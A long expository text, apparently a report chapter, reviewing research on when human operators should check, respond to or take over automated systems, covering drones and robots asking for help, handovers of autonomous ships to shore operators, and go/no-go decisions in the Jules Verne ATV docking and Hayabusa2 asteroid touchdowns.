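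Participants spent most of their time distracted, and they paid less direct attention to the mission with each hour. Those who paid more attention performed better, especially at tracking targets. The best performers either concentrated intensely throughout or stayed engaged while switching between the mission and other activities.

Operators took on extra work instead of just waiting for the next required task. Their total busy time settled at a similar level whatever the mission demanded, well above what it required. Busier operators did better at searching for and destroying targets but made it harder for the automation to track targets. This may be because, in a network where vehicles share tasks, an extra search can take a vehicle away from a target it was due to revisit.

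Low workload did not necessarily lower performance. Some of Hart's participants performed better than participants in an earlier study with a moderate workload, and others performed worse. So a designer cannot assume that a quiet mission will either help or harm the operator's performance.

The results fit the concern that people pay less attention between scheduled points, but Hart varied how much work participants had to do, not what they knew about its timing. An operator who expects nothing for 20 minutes might look away and return refreshed, while one who expects a request at any moment might be just as distracted and also tense. Testing this would require giving two groups the same low workload but only one a timeline, then introducing an unscheduled fault during a quiet period to see who notices it.

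Adding more scheduled checks could keep the operator involved, but it would also take up her time. If she had to spend 90 seconds checking each of the five drones in the earlier example every 15 minutes only to stay awake, half her time would go on checks that were unnecessary for the mission. Shorter checks, or checks that require real judgement about the state of the mission, would be easier to justify.

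### Asking only when the machine needs help

The alternative to a fixed schedule is to have each drone alert the operator when it has a problem. The main advantage is a faster response. If the operator checks a drone only at its scheduled point every 15 minutes, a fault that occurs at a random moment will go unattended for seven and a half minutes on average. Under the queueing assumptions above, a drone that could alert the operator immediately would wait 45 seconds.

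It would probably wait even less, because the operator would no longer be making unnecessary checks. If only one scheduled check in three turned up something that needed her, asking only in those cases would reduce her utilisation from 0.5 to about 0.17, and the average wait would be

0.167 × 90 / (2 × 0.833) ≈ 9 seconds.

These figures assume that a drone always detects when it needs help, never requests help unnecessarily, and gets the operator's attention immediately. The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy because a drone that has misidentified a target, for example, may show no sign of a problem.

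In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used records from 134 simulated exploration missions to train a robot to decide when to ask for help. Its software learned to estimate how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a human intervention would help. The robot tended to ask when it expected to make little progress alone and expected an intervention to help a lot.

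Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area. When it got into difficulty, they could place a point on the map for it to walk to. As a side task, they checked the robot's identification of objects in photographs throughout. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it asked whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third, it used what it had learned to decide when to ask.

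| Average per session | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to an intervention and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Time from request to renewed progress | Not applicable | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 14 per cent more ground with learned requests than with the fixed rule. All the differences between those two conditions were statistically significant except the one in time to renewed progress. Participants did not trust the robot significantly more or find its requests significantly more useful.

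Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of eight successful and nine unsuccessful requests per session under the fixed rule, compared with about seven successful and four unsuccessful under the learned method. Most of the reduction was therefore in unsuccessful requests.

A robot that never asks for help has no unsuccessful requests, so the success rate alone does not measure whether a robot asks often enough. Jiang, Paris and colleagues did not report how often the robot needed help but did not ask. The larger area explored suggests that missed requests were not a serious problem in these sessions, but in other missions a single missed request could matter more than a fifth of the ground covered.

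The participants were mostly novices, and the robot worked in one kind of environment. There was also only one robot, so requests never competed for the operator's attention. Two robots could make requests at the same moment even if each robot's requests were sensible on their own. To avoid that, they would have to share an estimate of how busy the operator was.

The experiment also did not include regular check-ins. With 10.7 requests in ten minutes, the learned method interrupted participants about every 56 seconds. A fourth session with prompts every 56 seconds, whether or not the robot was stuck, would have shown how much of the benefit came from choosing the right moments and how much from reminding people to look. Several participants valued the requests as reminders when they were absorbed in the photographs, and regular prompts could also serve that purpose.

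### Leaving the moment to the operator

A designer could use neither schedules nor requests and instead rely on the operator to notice trouble. How well this works depends on the operator's experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2025), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. They could send the robot to a new position once in each system, which ended the simulation. The researchers then calculated what the robot would have done next.

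The 11 novices intervened earlier than people with more experience, who were more inclined to let the robot try to free itself. After a novice intervened, the robot did not cover measurably more ground than it would have alone. Interventions by the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants led to significantly more coverage. In one of the four tunnel systems, though, the robot did better without human help.

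Novices were not aware of this weakness. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, slightly above the experienced group's 6.8 and well above the intermediate group's 4.2, although only 19 people gave ratings. An inexperienced operator could therefore intervene too soon and still feel confident in the decision.

Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. Requests would at least keep novices from stepping in when the robot could manage alone. But novices also chose poor positions for the robot, and a request alone would not show them where to send it. Indicating what kind of help the robot needs might be as valuable as indicating when it needs help.

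The limit of one intervention may have affected the timing, because a participant who acted early could not act again later. A real operator can make a small correction and watch what happens. The statistical tests also appear to have treated the 108 interventions as coming from 108 different people, although each participant made four. That makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are, and they were already uncertain because only five participants were experienced.

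### Signalling that help may be needed

A request for help is all or nothing, but a machine often can't determine with certainty whether it needs help. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested a display that gave remote operators a rough indication of risk. The operators supervised self-driving road vehicles, a task much like supervising drones. Twenty-four people each watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles for 15 minutes at a time, and had to identify any stuck vehicle and pass it to another operator.

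Each vehicle's video had a coloured border. Green meant the vehicle was moving, amber meant it had stopped but would probably continue, and red meant it might be unable to continue. The display also showed how long the vehicle had been stationary and a short message giving the reason. The border normally turned amber after ten seconds, but Bogg and Birrell left out this change for one vehicle at the end of each session.

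The researchers expected participants to miss more stuck vehicles without the amber alert, but they intervened significantly more often without it, both when a vehicle appeared to need help and when it did not. The alert seems to have reassured participants that the vehicle had detected that it was stopped. This prevented unnecessary interventions but also discouraged some that could have been useful.

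The result does not show how people would behave if they had never seen the alert. Participants had learned to expect amber after ten seconds, so its absence could have looked like a fault. The events without an alert always came last for that vehicle, when participants may have been tired or more inclined to act. Bogg and Birrell compared them with events of similar length, which makes it less likely that the longer stops alone explain the difference.

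In the rest of the experiment, participants were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still, with a correlation of 0.83. But the text messages had the strongest effect. When a vehicle requested help, participants provided it 92 per cent of the time, and when it did not, they left it alone 94 per cent of the time. Because participants followed the messages so closely, the outcome depends largely on how accurately the vehicle identifies when it needs help.

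Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when everything is normal and send no message when it is unsure. Confirming normal operation is sensible, but silence is risky because an operator cannot distinguish an unsure vehicle from one whose communications have failed. A message reporting uncertainty would avoid that confusion, although Bogg and Birrell did not test one.

Fifty-four per cent of the unnecessary interventions occurred while vehicles were picking up or dropping off passengers. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and participants could not follow their progress, so some began to suspect a malfunction. Participants suggested cameras inside the vehicle or further messages. It would be simpler to show the time by which the vehicle should leave. The operator could then attend to the rest of the fleet and check back at that time, instead of deciding every few seconds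 whether the stop had gone on too long.

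## What a shore operator needs to know before taking over a ship

Suppose a cargo ship crosses the open sea under automatic control, and a person on shore takes over as it approaches port. She works in a remote operations centre, where people supervise ships that may have no crew. She knows hours ahead, from the voyage plan, roughly when the ship will arrive. But she may have spent the morning supervising other ships, and she learns everything about this one through a screen.

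Few ships sail this way yet, though an international code for them took effect on 1 July 2026. According to *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a statement from IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, the code is voluntary and a binding version should come into force in 2032. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board. Because the master can be responsible while the automation is steering, the handover still has to make clear who has control at each moment.

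Research on ship takeovers has mostly dealt with unplanned ones, such as those prompted by alarms or emergency calls. Much of it also applies to a planned port approach, although operators may need a different amount of time.

### When she should start preparing

*Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) is a concept paper without participants. Porathe observes that port entrances, narrow passages and congested waters are largely predictable. A centre can therefore plan each operator's shift around them. Researchers in MUNIN, an early autonomous-ship project, envisaged one person watching six ships on the open ocean, fewer in difficult waters and probably only one during mooring. A planned handover would then begin at a time set in the shift schedule, when a colleague takes over the operator's other five ships.

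Porathe also wants the automation to track how quickly the operator can respond. Each operator would have a "readiness level" that changed over the shift, and the automation would issue its requests earlier when she was supervising several ships. He says she might need six seconds or six minutes. An officer already following the situation may need only seconds, while one who has been busy with another ship will more likely need minutes.

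In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. They reasoned that a conventional ship is autonomous from the captain's point of view, because it runs without him until somebody calls. The captains estimated how long they took to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. For two particular calls, they also estimated how much time had been available.

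| Call to the bridge | Average time needed | Average time available |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 min | Not asked |
| Routine calls in general | 6.1 min | Not asked |
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 min | 10.3 min |
| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 min | 8.1 min |

In the most stressful emergencies, the average times leave five minutes for the manoeuvre and any margin. But the slowest captains said they needed up to 10 minutes in an emergency and 30 for a routine call. More experienced captains were no faster.

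Captains in the study by Wróbel and colleagues responded to emergencies at about the same speed but took twice as long to respond to routine calls, so the paper's conclusion that urgency makes little difference holds only for the emergencies. On routine calls, captains presumably finish what they are doing first, much as drivers do when a takeover has no deadline. A planned port approach is more like a routine call than an emergency, so six minutes is a better starting point than three for estimating response time.

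All these calls were unscheduled, and the figures come from memory. The figures also include the walk to the bridge, which a shore operator can avoid if she knows the handover time and is already at her console. But a captain has been living on the ship, and he can look out of the window and question the officer who called him. The operator doesn't have that view and may not have an officer to question. Nobody has measured whether being at her console in advance outweighs these disadvantages.

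A cautious planner could allow for the slowest routine response. At 12 knots, a ship covers 1.2 nautical miles in the average time for a routine call and six in half an hour. An operator can start preparing half an hour before a port approach because the centre knows when the ship will arrive, but would rarely have that much warning of a collision alarm.

The takeover request might come only two minutes before the handover point. That may be plenty if the operator has used the half hour to prepare. But if she has spent it on another ship, she is in much the same position as a captain woken by a telephone call, with less time than most of the captains said they needed.

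### What she has to find out

*Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis by Lynch (2025), gives the fullest account of what shore operators look for. Lynch interviewed seven people who had operated uncrewed vessels and four experts in their development, trials or certification. She asked them to imagine supervising a vessel from shore while it surveyed a coastal area in parallel lines. They described what they would look at, what they would do and which past experiences they would draw on.

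Nobody took over a ship during these interviews, and the imagined survey included no planned handover, so the findings cannot show how long an operator needs to absorb the information. But an operator who joins a voyage near its end needs much the same information as one who has watched throughout, so the items on the list should still apply. Most of the items in this table come from Lynch's interviews, and the last is central to Porathe's proposals. The consequences listed are illustrative.

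| What the operator needs to know | What could happen at a port approach without it |
|---|---|
| Position, heading, speed and planned route | She enters the channel on the wrong side |
| Nearby vessels and those about to leave port | A departing ferry surprises her |
| Wind, current, swell and visibility | The ship drifts sideways as it slows |
| How this ship turns and stops | She begins a turn too late |
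| Faults, and sensors with out-of-date readings | She relies on a position that has stopped updating |
| The quality and delay of the radio link | Her commands arrive late or not at all |
| The automation's mode and next action | She works against a manoeuvre already under way |
| What the ship will do if nobody takes over | She does not know how long she can safely wait |

Some of these items are easy to display but hard to check. An operator can use a port's list of expected ship movements to learn which vessels to look for, and can find them on radar or through AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their identity and position. One of Lynch's interviewees had met fishermen in canoes that carried neither a transmitter nor a radar reflector. Boats like these can be missing from the traffic display, and the canoes were also hard to see on camera against the white-capped waves.

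Handling is difficult because it varies from ship to ship. One operator explained that when he reduced engine speed below 25 per cent and ordered a large change of course, his vessel switched to a manoeuvring mode, and he then expected it to turn tightly. Someone who had learned on another vessel would not expect that. If one of the operators has handled the ship before, it makes sense to assign her the approach, or at least to include the ship's peculiarities in the handover.

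Operators can stop noticing faults they have got used to. One interviewee described an alarm that operators stopped investigating because it was "always an alarm". A colleague who takes over the ship may not know whether anyone has checked the cause. The handover should therefore distinguish faults that someone has investigated from those that people have learned to ignore. Out-of-date readings need the same attention, since a position display that looked right but was wrong led to the grounding of the Royal Majesty.

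Operators also lose what mariners call ship sense, the feel of a vessel's motion, sound and vibration. The people Lynch interviewed used substitutes such as a display of the roll angle. One described seeing on camera that the vessel was rolling far too much for the forecast swell of 0.1 metres, though he could not judge the height of the waves from the picture.

Fifty-three per cent of the remarks Lynch classified concerned information from the displays or surroundings, and 15 per cent concerned the operator's own knowledge and experience. These figures may understate the importance of experience, because several of her questions asked directly which information people would use, and experienced operators may rely on knowledge they no longer think to mention.

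### If nobody takes over

Porathe has designed a screen for an operator who has just heard an alarm and knows nothing about the situation. In his example, another ship is approaching on the port side and may collide with the operator's ship. An icon shows the type of encounter and the direction of the other ship. A shrinking red pie chart shows how much time is left before the automation carries out its proposed manoeuvre. The screen also shows the weather, the automation's assessment of the situation and alternatives the operator can choose with a click.

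The countdown shows the operator how long she has to decide and what will happen if she does nothing. Porathe insists that the automation must never simply hand the ship to an unprepared operator. Some requests will go unanswered because radio links fail, so the ship needs an acceptable plan for those occasions. The IMO's new code covers the "fallback state" in its own section, separate from contingency plans and human oversight.

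Porathe's example of a bad default comes from the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost power in a storm off Norway in 2019 with 1,373 people on board. Low lubricating oil had triggered an automatic shutdown of the diesel generators. The ship drifted to within about a ship's length of running aground before the crew restored power. From an interim investigation and press reports, Porathe infers that the system protected the engines without letting the crew postpone the shutdown, although sheltered water was only half an hour away. He would have given the crew a button to defer the shutdown.

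Stopping the engines when nobody takes over may be a safe default in harbour but a dangerous one near rocks in a gale. With a planned handover, the planner can choose a place where the default is safe. If the default is to wait, the handover should come before the narrow channel, while there is still room to turn or circle. When an alarm prompts the handover instead, the ship has to respond wherever it is.

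Porathe designed his screen for unscheduled alarms, but most of it would also suit a scheduled takeover for a port approach. The countdown would run to the last place where the ship can safely wait. The operator already knows why she is taking over, so the space that explains the alarm could show what has changed since she last read the voyage plan, such as a delayed ferry or a failed camera.

### Confirming that she is ready

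*MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice Version 4*, an older edition of Maritime UK's industry code, treats the change of control as something to settle in advance. In its briefing checklist for the planned recovery of an uncrewed vessel, the team records whether the control centre is ready, whether the communications check is complete, and whether the support team or main control has control during the recovery. The briefing also covers the handover of control and ends with a summary of the main phases and timings. The checklist is a practical model for a port approach, although it does not prove that the procedure works.

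On the cargo ship, the automation might keep control while the operator reads the briefing and checks it against the radar and cameras. She would test the link with a harmless command, such as a small change of speed, and watch for the response. She would then state the ship's position, the automation's mode and the next hazard. Finally, she would take control with a deliberate action, and the display would confirm that she had it. If she hadn't completed these steps by the last safe waiting place, the ship would wait there.

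Porathe suggests that the operator take control by pressing a button on top of a joystick. He doubts that operators who seldom steer will stay skilled enough to manoeuvre a ship entirely by hand, so they might normally set a heading and speed and leave the rudder and engines to the automation. The display then has to make clear which decisions the operator is now responsible for.

Handovers between operators need the same care. Lynch recommends standard procedures for them, including a statement of the automation's mode. Without that statement, the incoming operator may know where the ship is but not which tasks the automation is doing.

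Lynch's analysis of an accident with a Watchkeeper, a British military drone, shows why the mode needs its own check. The drone was landing automatically at West Wales Airport. Its system did not detect contact with the ground in time, so the drone abandoned the landing and began to climb for another attempt. The crew saw grass on the video feed and believed the drone had landed beside the runway, so one of the pilots cut the engine. The drone fell from 40 feet and glided across a road into a tree.

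The landing was a planned stage, so the crew knew when they had to pay attention and which messages should appear. A display in front of them showed that the automation had abandoned the landing, but the alert was easy to miss and the video was compelling. The drone had strayed from the centreline on earlier landings there, which may have made it easier to misjudge the automation's mode from the video. Lynch reconstructed the pilots' thinking from the accident report and discussions with experts, so the details are uncertain. The crew had about six seconds, whereas a ship's operator usually has minutes, but an operator could still make the same mistake by inferring the automation's mode from a camera picture instead of reading it.

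Asking an operator whether she understands the situation is a weak test of whether she does. In a bridge simulator, seven second-year deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship through eight traffic scenarios based on real ferry crossings in a Norwegian fjord. An alert called the officer to the bridge, where a chart showed the automation's planned route around the other vessels. The officer had one to two minutes to decide whether to intervene before the automation acted. Independent experts had judged beforehand which of the plans were unsafe or poor.

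This method counts two kinds of success separately:

sensitivity = necessary interventions made in time / all runs that needed one

specificity = runs correctly left alone / all runs that needed no intervention.

Half of the 56 runs needed an intervention. One officer intervened in seven of his eight scenarios. He caught all four bad plans (a sensitivity of 1) but also overrode three of the four good ones (a specificity of 0.25), so he was right in only five scenarios. Another officer intervened just twice and must have missed at least two bad plans.

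Officers did well in simple traffic and worse in complicated traffic. In one scenario, five of the seven intervened unnecessarily, and two of them brought the ship into a close encounter without realising it. Their ratings of how well they understood the automation had no clear relationship to how often they were right. An operator who says she is ready may therefore be mistaken, which is a reason to have her state the mode and the next hazard aloud.

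Several officers understood and agreed with the proposed manoeuvre but intervened unnecessarily because they wanted to carry it out sooner. A button to approve the plan immediately would have let them do this without taking over the steering.

The officers in the simulator knew that every run would contain a difficult encounter, but the alerts were unscheduled and they had no chance to study the traffic early. A port approach is often as busy as the harder scenarios, so one or two minutes is probably too short for an unprepared operator. The experiment did not vary preparation time, so it cannot show how much better an operator would do with half an hour.

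### Whether more information helps

Shore operators already have a lot to learn before taking over a ship, and designers could also show them the automation's reasons, its confidence in each sensor and its predictions for every nearby vessel. Researchers call showing this information transparency. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships, published between 2015 and March 2025, to find out how transparency affects operators.

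Explanations improved understanding more consistently than they improved trust, and extra layers of transparency did not reliably improve situation awareness. These findings are compatible, since an operator can understand why the ship is about to turn to starboard and still fail to notice a small boat on that side. An explanation directs her attention to what the automation has detected, which may not include the boat.

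Some of the evidence is favourable. Lynch cites an experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues in which a more transparent system for avoiding collisions and groundings improved awareness without detectably affecting workload. Zhang and colleagues describe a voice system that prompted beginners about the situation around them. In a simulator, it improved their decisions and their awareness, which was measured with freeze probes. The prompts may have helped because they showed beginners what they should attend to next when they did not yet know where to look.

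A camera view can also change a decision without clearly improving it. Zhang and colleagues report that, in a Norwegian bridge simulator, an operator with radar information and a narrow camera view chose a more cautious manoeuvre than with radar information alone, slowing down before turning sharply. The camera showed enough to cause concern but perhaps too little to resolve it, and the operator said afterwards that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment.

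Preferences are a poor guide to how much information to show an operator. In a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, 11 of 32 participants wanted onboard cameras with a view all around the ship, and five wanted large screens showing every vessel at once. They expected these to improve awareness and reduce mental effort, but the survey did not test this. A camera picture that appeared to show exactly what was happening had misled the Watchkeeper crew.

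Much of the advice on transparency has never been properly tested. Many of the displays Zhang and colleagues reviewed exist only as concepts or simulations, and there is little evidence from ships in regular operation. They propose adapting the amount and timing of explanations to the risk and the operator's workload. That seems sensible, but they present it as a framework and report no trial. An adaptive display could also hide information at the moment an operator has learned to look for it.

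Overload is most worrying when an alarm calls the operator in, because she must take in everything at once. Before a planned handover, she can read the port's movement list, the ship's handling notes and its known faults well in advance, because these change slowly. She needs to check traffic, mode and link quality just before she takes control. Spreading the material out should let her have more information in total with less on the screen when she takes over, but this is an inference from the overload problem that researchers would have to test.

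Even with a good display at the handover, the period afterwards is demanding. Zhang and colleagues cite a hazard analysis that identified about 51 per cent more ways for an operator's decisions to go wrong under remote control than under supervision. The analysis counted possible errors, not how likely they were. Still, the difference is a reason to keep the screen uncluttered once the operator is in control, when she has to navigate as well as read.

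### A summary or a continuous watch

An operator could prepare by reading a summary shortly before the port approach or by monitoring the ship throughout the voyage. Continuous monitoring is hard to reconcile with the economics of remote operation. Under the six-ship plan, Zhang and colleagues report, an operator would inspect each vessel for about 10 minutes every hour. Her utilisation would be

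6 × 10 / 60 = 1,

with no time left for anything unexpected. Each ship would also go uninspected for 50 minutes at a stretch, in which it would travel 10 nautical miles at 12 knots. She would be watching continuously, but no individual ship would have a continuous watch. Zhang and colleagues add that current displays struggle to support good monitoring of even one vessel.

Giving the operator a single ship would spare her from dividing her attention among several, but it would create another problem. People are poor at watching reliable automation for hours, and Porathe expects boredom on long ocean passages. An operator who has nominally monitored a ship since dawn may know less about it than one who read a good summary five minutes ago. The summary also takes little time, can focus on what has changed, and arrives when she has a reason to read it.

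A written summary contains only what its author or the automation knew to include. It would have left out the canoes if the sensors had missed them, and it would have repeated the forecast of a 0.1-metre swell. A clear, confidently worded summary may encourage automation bias because nothing in it shows what is missing. An operator who has watched the ship for a while may notice that it rolls more than it should or keeps drifting to one side of its route, and she learns how it responds before she has to control it.

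The captains' experience suggests that the source of a summary matters too. Of the 37 most stressful calls they commented on, they rated the officer's handover fully effective in 27 and the bridge's alarms and messages fully effective in 18. An officer can answer questions and mention something odd that fits no category on a display. The comparison is imperfect, though, because alarms have to attract attention before anyone explains anything, and officers could use them when briefing the captain.

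A planned handover gives the operator time both to read a summary and to watch the ship before she takes control. She could read the summary half an hour ahead, pass her other ships to a colleague, and then watch only this one while the automation still steers, looking for errors in the summary. In fifteen minutes at 12 knots, the ship would cover three nautical miles, enough for her to compare its movement with the forecast and see whether nearby vessels behave as predicted. If a colleague has been supervising the ship, they could talk briefly at the start of the watch about anything the summary left out.

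No published trial has compared these arrangements for ships. Researchers could give one group of operators the summary, a second group 15 minutes of watching, and a third group both. The summary would contain one deliberate error, such as understating the current. Every group would know the handover time and receive the same two-minute takeover request. A freeze probe just before the request would show who had found the error, and the approach would show whether finding it changed how they handled the ship.

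## Go/no-go points in space missions and reactor start-up

Many space missions include pauses for human decisions. The spacecraft flies itself to a set point or stage, and controllers on the ground decide whether it should continue ("go") or not ("no-go"). They know long in advance roughly when each decision is due and which readings it will depend on.

### The last 250 metres to the space station

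The Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV) was a 20-tonne uncrewed cargo ship that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to the International Space Station. The first one, Jules Verne, docked on 3 April 2008. According to ESA's *ATV 1 Jules Verne operations*, the ship paused at a series of station-keeping points during its approach while mission control checked it. The news site Spaceflight Now published the planned timeline, which had a go/no-go decision at each of the last three stops.

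| Stop | Distance | Planned length | What had to be right | Who had to agree | Without a go-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 249 m | 37 min | Docking sensors on, approach angle within 7.5 degrees | Controllers in Toulouse, with Moscow's authorisation | Ship holds, crew reports any fault |
| S4 | 19 m | 15 min | Ship aligned with the port, position within agreed limits | Same | Ship holds, crew can send it away |
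| S41 | 11 m | 5 min | Position and motion within agreed limits | Same, plus the station's crew | Ship holds, crew can send it away |

Jules Verne was due to spend 57 of the last 84 minutes of its approach standing still relative to the station. Controllers in Toulouse sent the command to leave each stop. ESA's *Jules Verne* explains that they needed Moscow's authorisation because the ship docked at the Russian end of the station. They also coordinated the approach with Houston.

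The ship needed a command to continue, so without one it would presumably have held its position. But the approach depended on sunlight and on Russian tracking stations, so controllers had to abort if delays added up to more than 20 minutes, according to ESA. *Jules Verne ATV given 'go' for docking* (2008) reports that the next chance to dock would have come 48 hours later.

The astronauts watched the ship on a video screen and could interrupt its approach with four commands, but they did not fly it. "Hold" stopped the ship, "retreat" sent it back towards an earlier stop, and "escape" sent it away from the station. "Abort" did the same as "escape" but used separate hardware and software, in case the main computers had failed. ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control* adds that when the ship was more than 20 metres away, the crew's main job was to report problems, because controllers still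 had time to choose the best response. Closer in, the crew could send the ship away themselves. The ship would reach the station about three minutes after leaving its last stop, so a discussion with Toulouse might have taken too long.

At that last stop, controllers could not yet confirm everything that mattered for a safe docking. The ship's accuracy improved until the moment of contact, so at 11 metres it might not have met all the conditions for touching the station. *Atv Jules Verne*, De Pasquale's paper on the flight, reports that during the rehearsals the team checked that the ship was flying as designed between 19 and 11 metres. They inferred that it would continue to do so, because it used the same control modes all the way in. At 12 metres, the ship was in fact already within the mechanical limits for docking, closing at less than 7 cm per second and less than 10 cm off centre.

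### Decisions made before the flight

During Jules Verne's second rehearsal, its approach angle at the S3 stop stayed below 0.5 degrees, against a limit of 7.5 degrees. The controller only had to compare the two numbers. Engineers had already settled the harder question of how far off course the ship could be and still approach safely, and the three control centres had agreed on the limit in their Joint Flight Rules.

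The flight rules described what to decide in different situations throughout the mission. ESA's *Flight rules* says the rules came from year-long studies in which engineers devised and tested combinations of failures. Slides by Charlotte Beskow, an ESA engineer who worked on all five ATV missions, describe a related set of 14 volumes that set out who did what and when in every part of the mission, and what to do if something went wrong (Beskow, in *The ESA Automated Transfer Vehicle*).

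This preparation makes a five-minute decision feasible, because three control centres could hardly negotiate a safe approach angle from scratch while a 20-tonne ship hovered outside. A written limit is also harder to relax under pressure, for instance when another ten minutes of delay would set the team back two days. But a badly chosen limit will be wrong every time, and a controller who only has to compare two numbers has little reason to question it.

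The rules can specify a hold or a retreat when a reading is outside its limit. Failures that nobody foresaw are more difficult. According to ESA's *ATV-CC control teams and control rooms*, a separate management team made the decisions in off-nominal situations, while the flight control team ran normal operations. During a docking attempt, the managers would still have had only minutes to decide before the delay forced an abort, which would then have given them two days to study the problem.

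Backup equipment can allow a go decision after a failure that would otherwise require a no-go. Designers required the ATV to keep all its functions after one failure and to remain safe after a second. When a pressure sensor failed early in the fourth ATV's rendezvous, the ship lost a complete propulsion chain, but it finished the rendezvous using a different combination of thrusters.

The team also tested the default actions before relying on them. On 29 March 2008, Jules Verne flew to 3.5 km from the station and carried out an escape manoeuvre. Two days later it practised retreating, holding and resuming, then continued to 11 metres and withdrew. Teams from all three control centres reviewed the results before the station's managers allowed it to dock. Testing the default is a sensible precaution for any system that waits or withdraws without approval for the next step, since operators otherwise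 find out whether it works only when they need it.

The Jules Verne flight showed that the procedure was workable, but it did not measure how much the stops improved decisions. The spacecraft stayed well inside the limits during both rehearsals and the docking itself, so the controllers never had to catch a bad approach. A simulator study that included faulty approaches could test whether written criteria help controllers catch more of them.

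### Descending to an asteroid by remote decision

Controllers in Toulouse could follow the ATV almost in real time. The Japanese space agency, JAXA, could not do this with Hayabusa2, which collected samples from the asteroid Ryugu, because signals took 33 to 40 minutes to make the round trip, according to the mission team's paper, *Hayabusa2 mission status* (Tsuda, Saiki and colleagues, 2020).

The team divided each descent into "gates". JAXA's *Main Schedule for the TD1-L08E1 operation* (2019) lists what operators would verify at each gate for the first touchdown, on 21 February 2019. At Gate 1, with the spacecraft about 20 km from the asteroid, they checked its telemetry before starting the descent. At Gate 2, at about 5 km, they confirmed that it had slowed down. Gate 3 was the decision to let it make the final descent on its own. The later gates confirmed that it had climbed away safely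 and could return to its starting position.

When operators made their decision at Gate 3, their data were 19 minutes old, and their command needed another 19 minutes to arrive. Of the times below, those of the decision, the touchdown and its confirmation come from the *hyb2 mission event timeline*, a record of the mission's operations. The first and third times were calculated from the signal delay, and the first three altitudes are estimates from JAXA's schedule.

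| Event | Time (UTC) | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft sends the latest data available at the decision | 20:51 | 430 m |
| Operators decide "go" | 21:10 | 350 m |
| Earliest time a command could arrive | 21:29 | 270 m |
| Spacecraft begins hovering | 22:08 | 45 m |
| Touchdown | 22:29 | 0 m |
| Confirmation reaches Earth | 22:48 | Climbing |

The spacecraft descended about 160 metres between sending the data and the earliest possible reply. That was acceptable at 430 metres, but below 160 metres the spacecraft could have reached the ground before a reply arrived. People had to make their last useful decision well before the most dangerous part of the descent.

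For the final 45 metres, people set the go/no-go criteria, but the onboard software applied them without human involvement at four check points. Hayabusa2 had to find and start tracking a reflective marker it had dropped earlier, switch from one laser altimeter to another, settle at 8.5 metres, and then get into the right position and attitude for the final fall. If it failed any check, it would abort and climb.

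The gates were more flexible than they may appear. Operators started the first touchdown descent five hours late because of a safety check, as AP reported, yet Hayabusa2 did not miss its chance to land. Normally it would have descended at 0.4 metres per second, so it was

5 × 3,600 × 0.4 = 7,200 metres

behind the plan. Operators increased the speed to 0.9 metres per second. At an extra half a metre per second, the spacecraft would need four hours to catch up, and the record shows that it did so in four hours and twenty minutes. The spare speed gave the team time to investigate before committing themselves.

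A descent could still fail after passing every gate. In May 2019, operators gave a "go" at all three gates of a rehearsal, but Hayabusa2 aborted automatically at about 50 metres because the sensitivity of its laser altimeter was set wrongly. The abort came 51 minutes after the Gate 3 decision, and news of it took nearly 16 minutes more to reach Earth. An earlier rehearsal had ended at 600 metres because the altimeter's settings did not suit such a dark surface. Tsuda and colleagues list only two aborted descents up to October 2019, and the spacecraft itself stopped both.

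The human gates may still have been useful. The five-hour check may have prevented a failure, and operators might have stopped a different fault at Gate 3. But both aborts show why criteria for people need to be backed by criteria for the machine, especially when a problem may appear only after the last human decision.

Each descent involved 20 to 40 specially trained operators, and the manual for the touchdown alone was about 20,000 lines long, according to NEC, a contractor on the mission. Training sessions simulated the signal delay. JSME's *Technology and Operation of Hayabusa2’s Underground Investigation on Unexplored Celestial Body* describes a year of concentrated training before arrival, during which the team looked for problems and revised its procedures. Such sessions can expose an otherwise sound rule that takes too long to apply. The training may have helped the mission succeed,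 but there was no untrained team for comparison.

### Planning for the next contact

Signal delay and the rotation of the Earth determine when people can take part in a distant mission. Ground stations lose contact with a spacecraft as the Earth turns, so JAXA scheduled contact through stations in Japan, Australia, Spain and California. It also timed its shifts around the gates. The "Go/NoGo" shift started an hour before the team was due to begin checking at Gate 3 and overlapped with the previous shift for half an hour, so the operators could learn what had happened before making the decision.

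Sometimes operators cannot intervene for weeks. In late 2018, Ryugu passed close to the Sun as seen from Earth, so the team expected no communication with Hayabusa2. They put the spacecraft on a path that would carry it up to 108 km from the asteroid and then back, and planned small corrections for when Ryugu appeared farther from the Sun. Their choice of orbit set the default action, because the spacecraft would have drifted back towards Ryugu even without another command.

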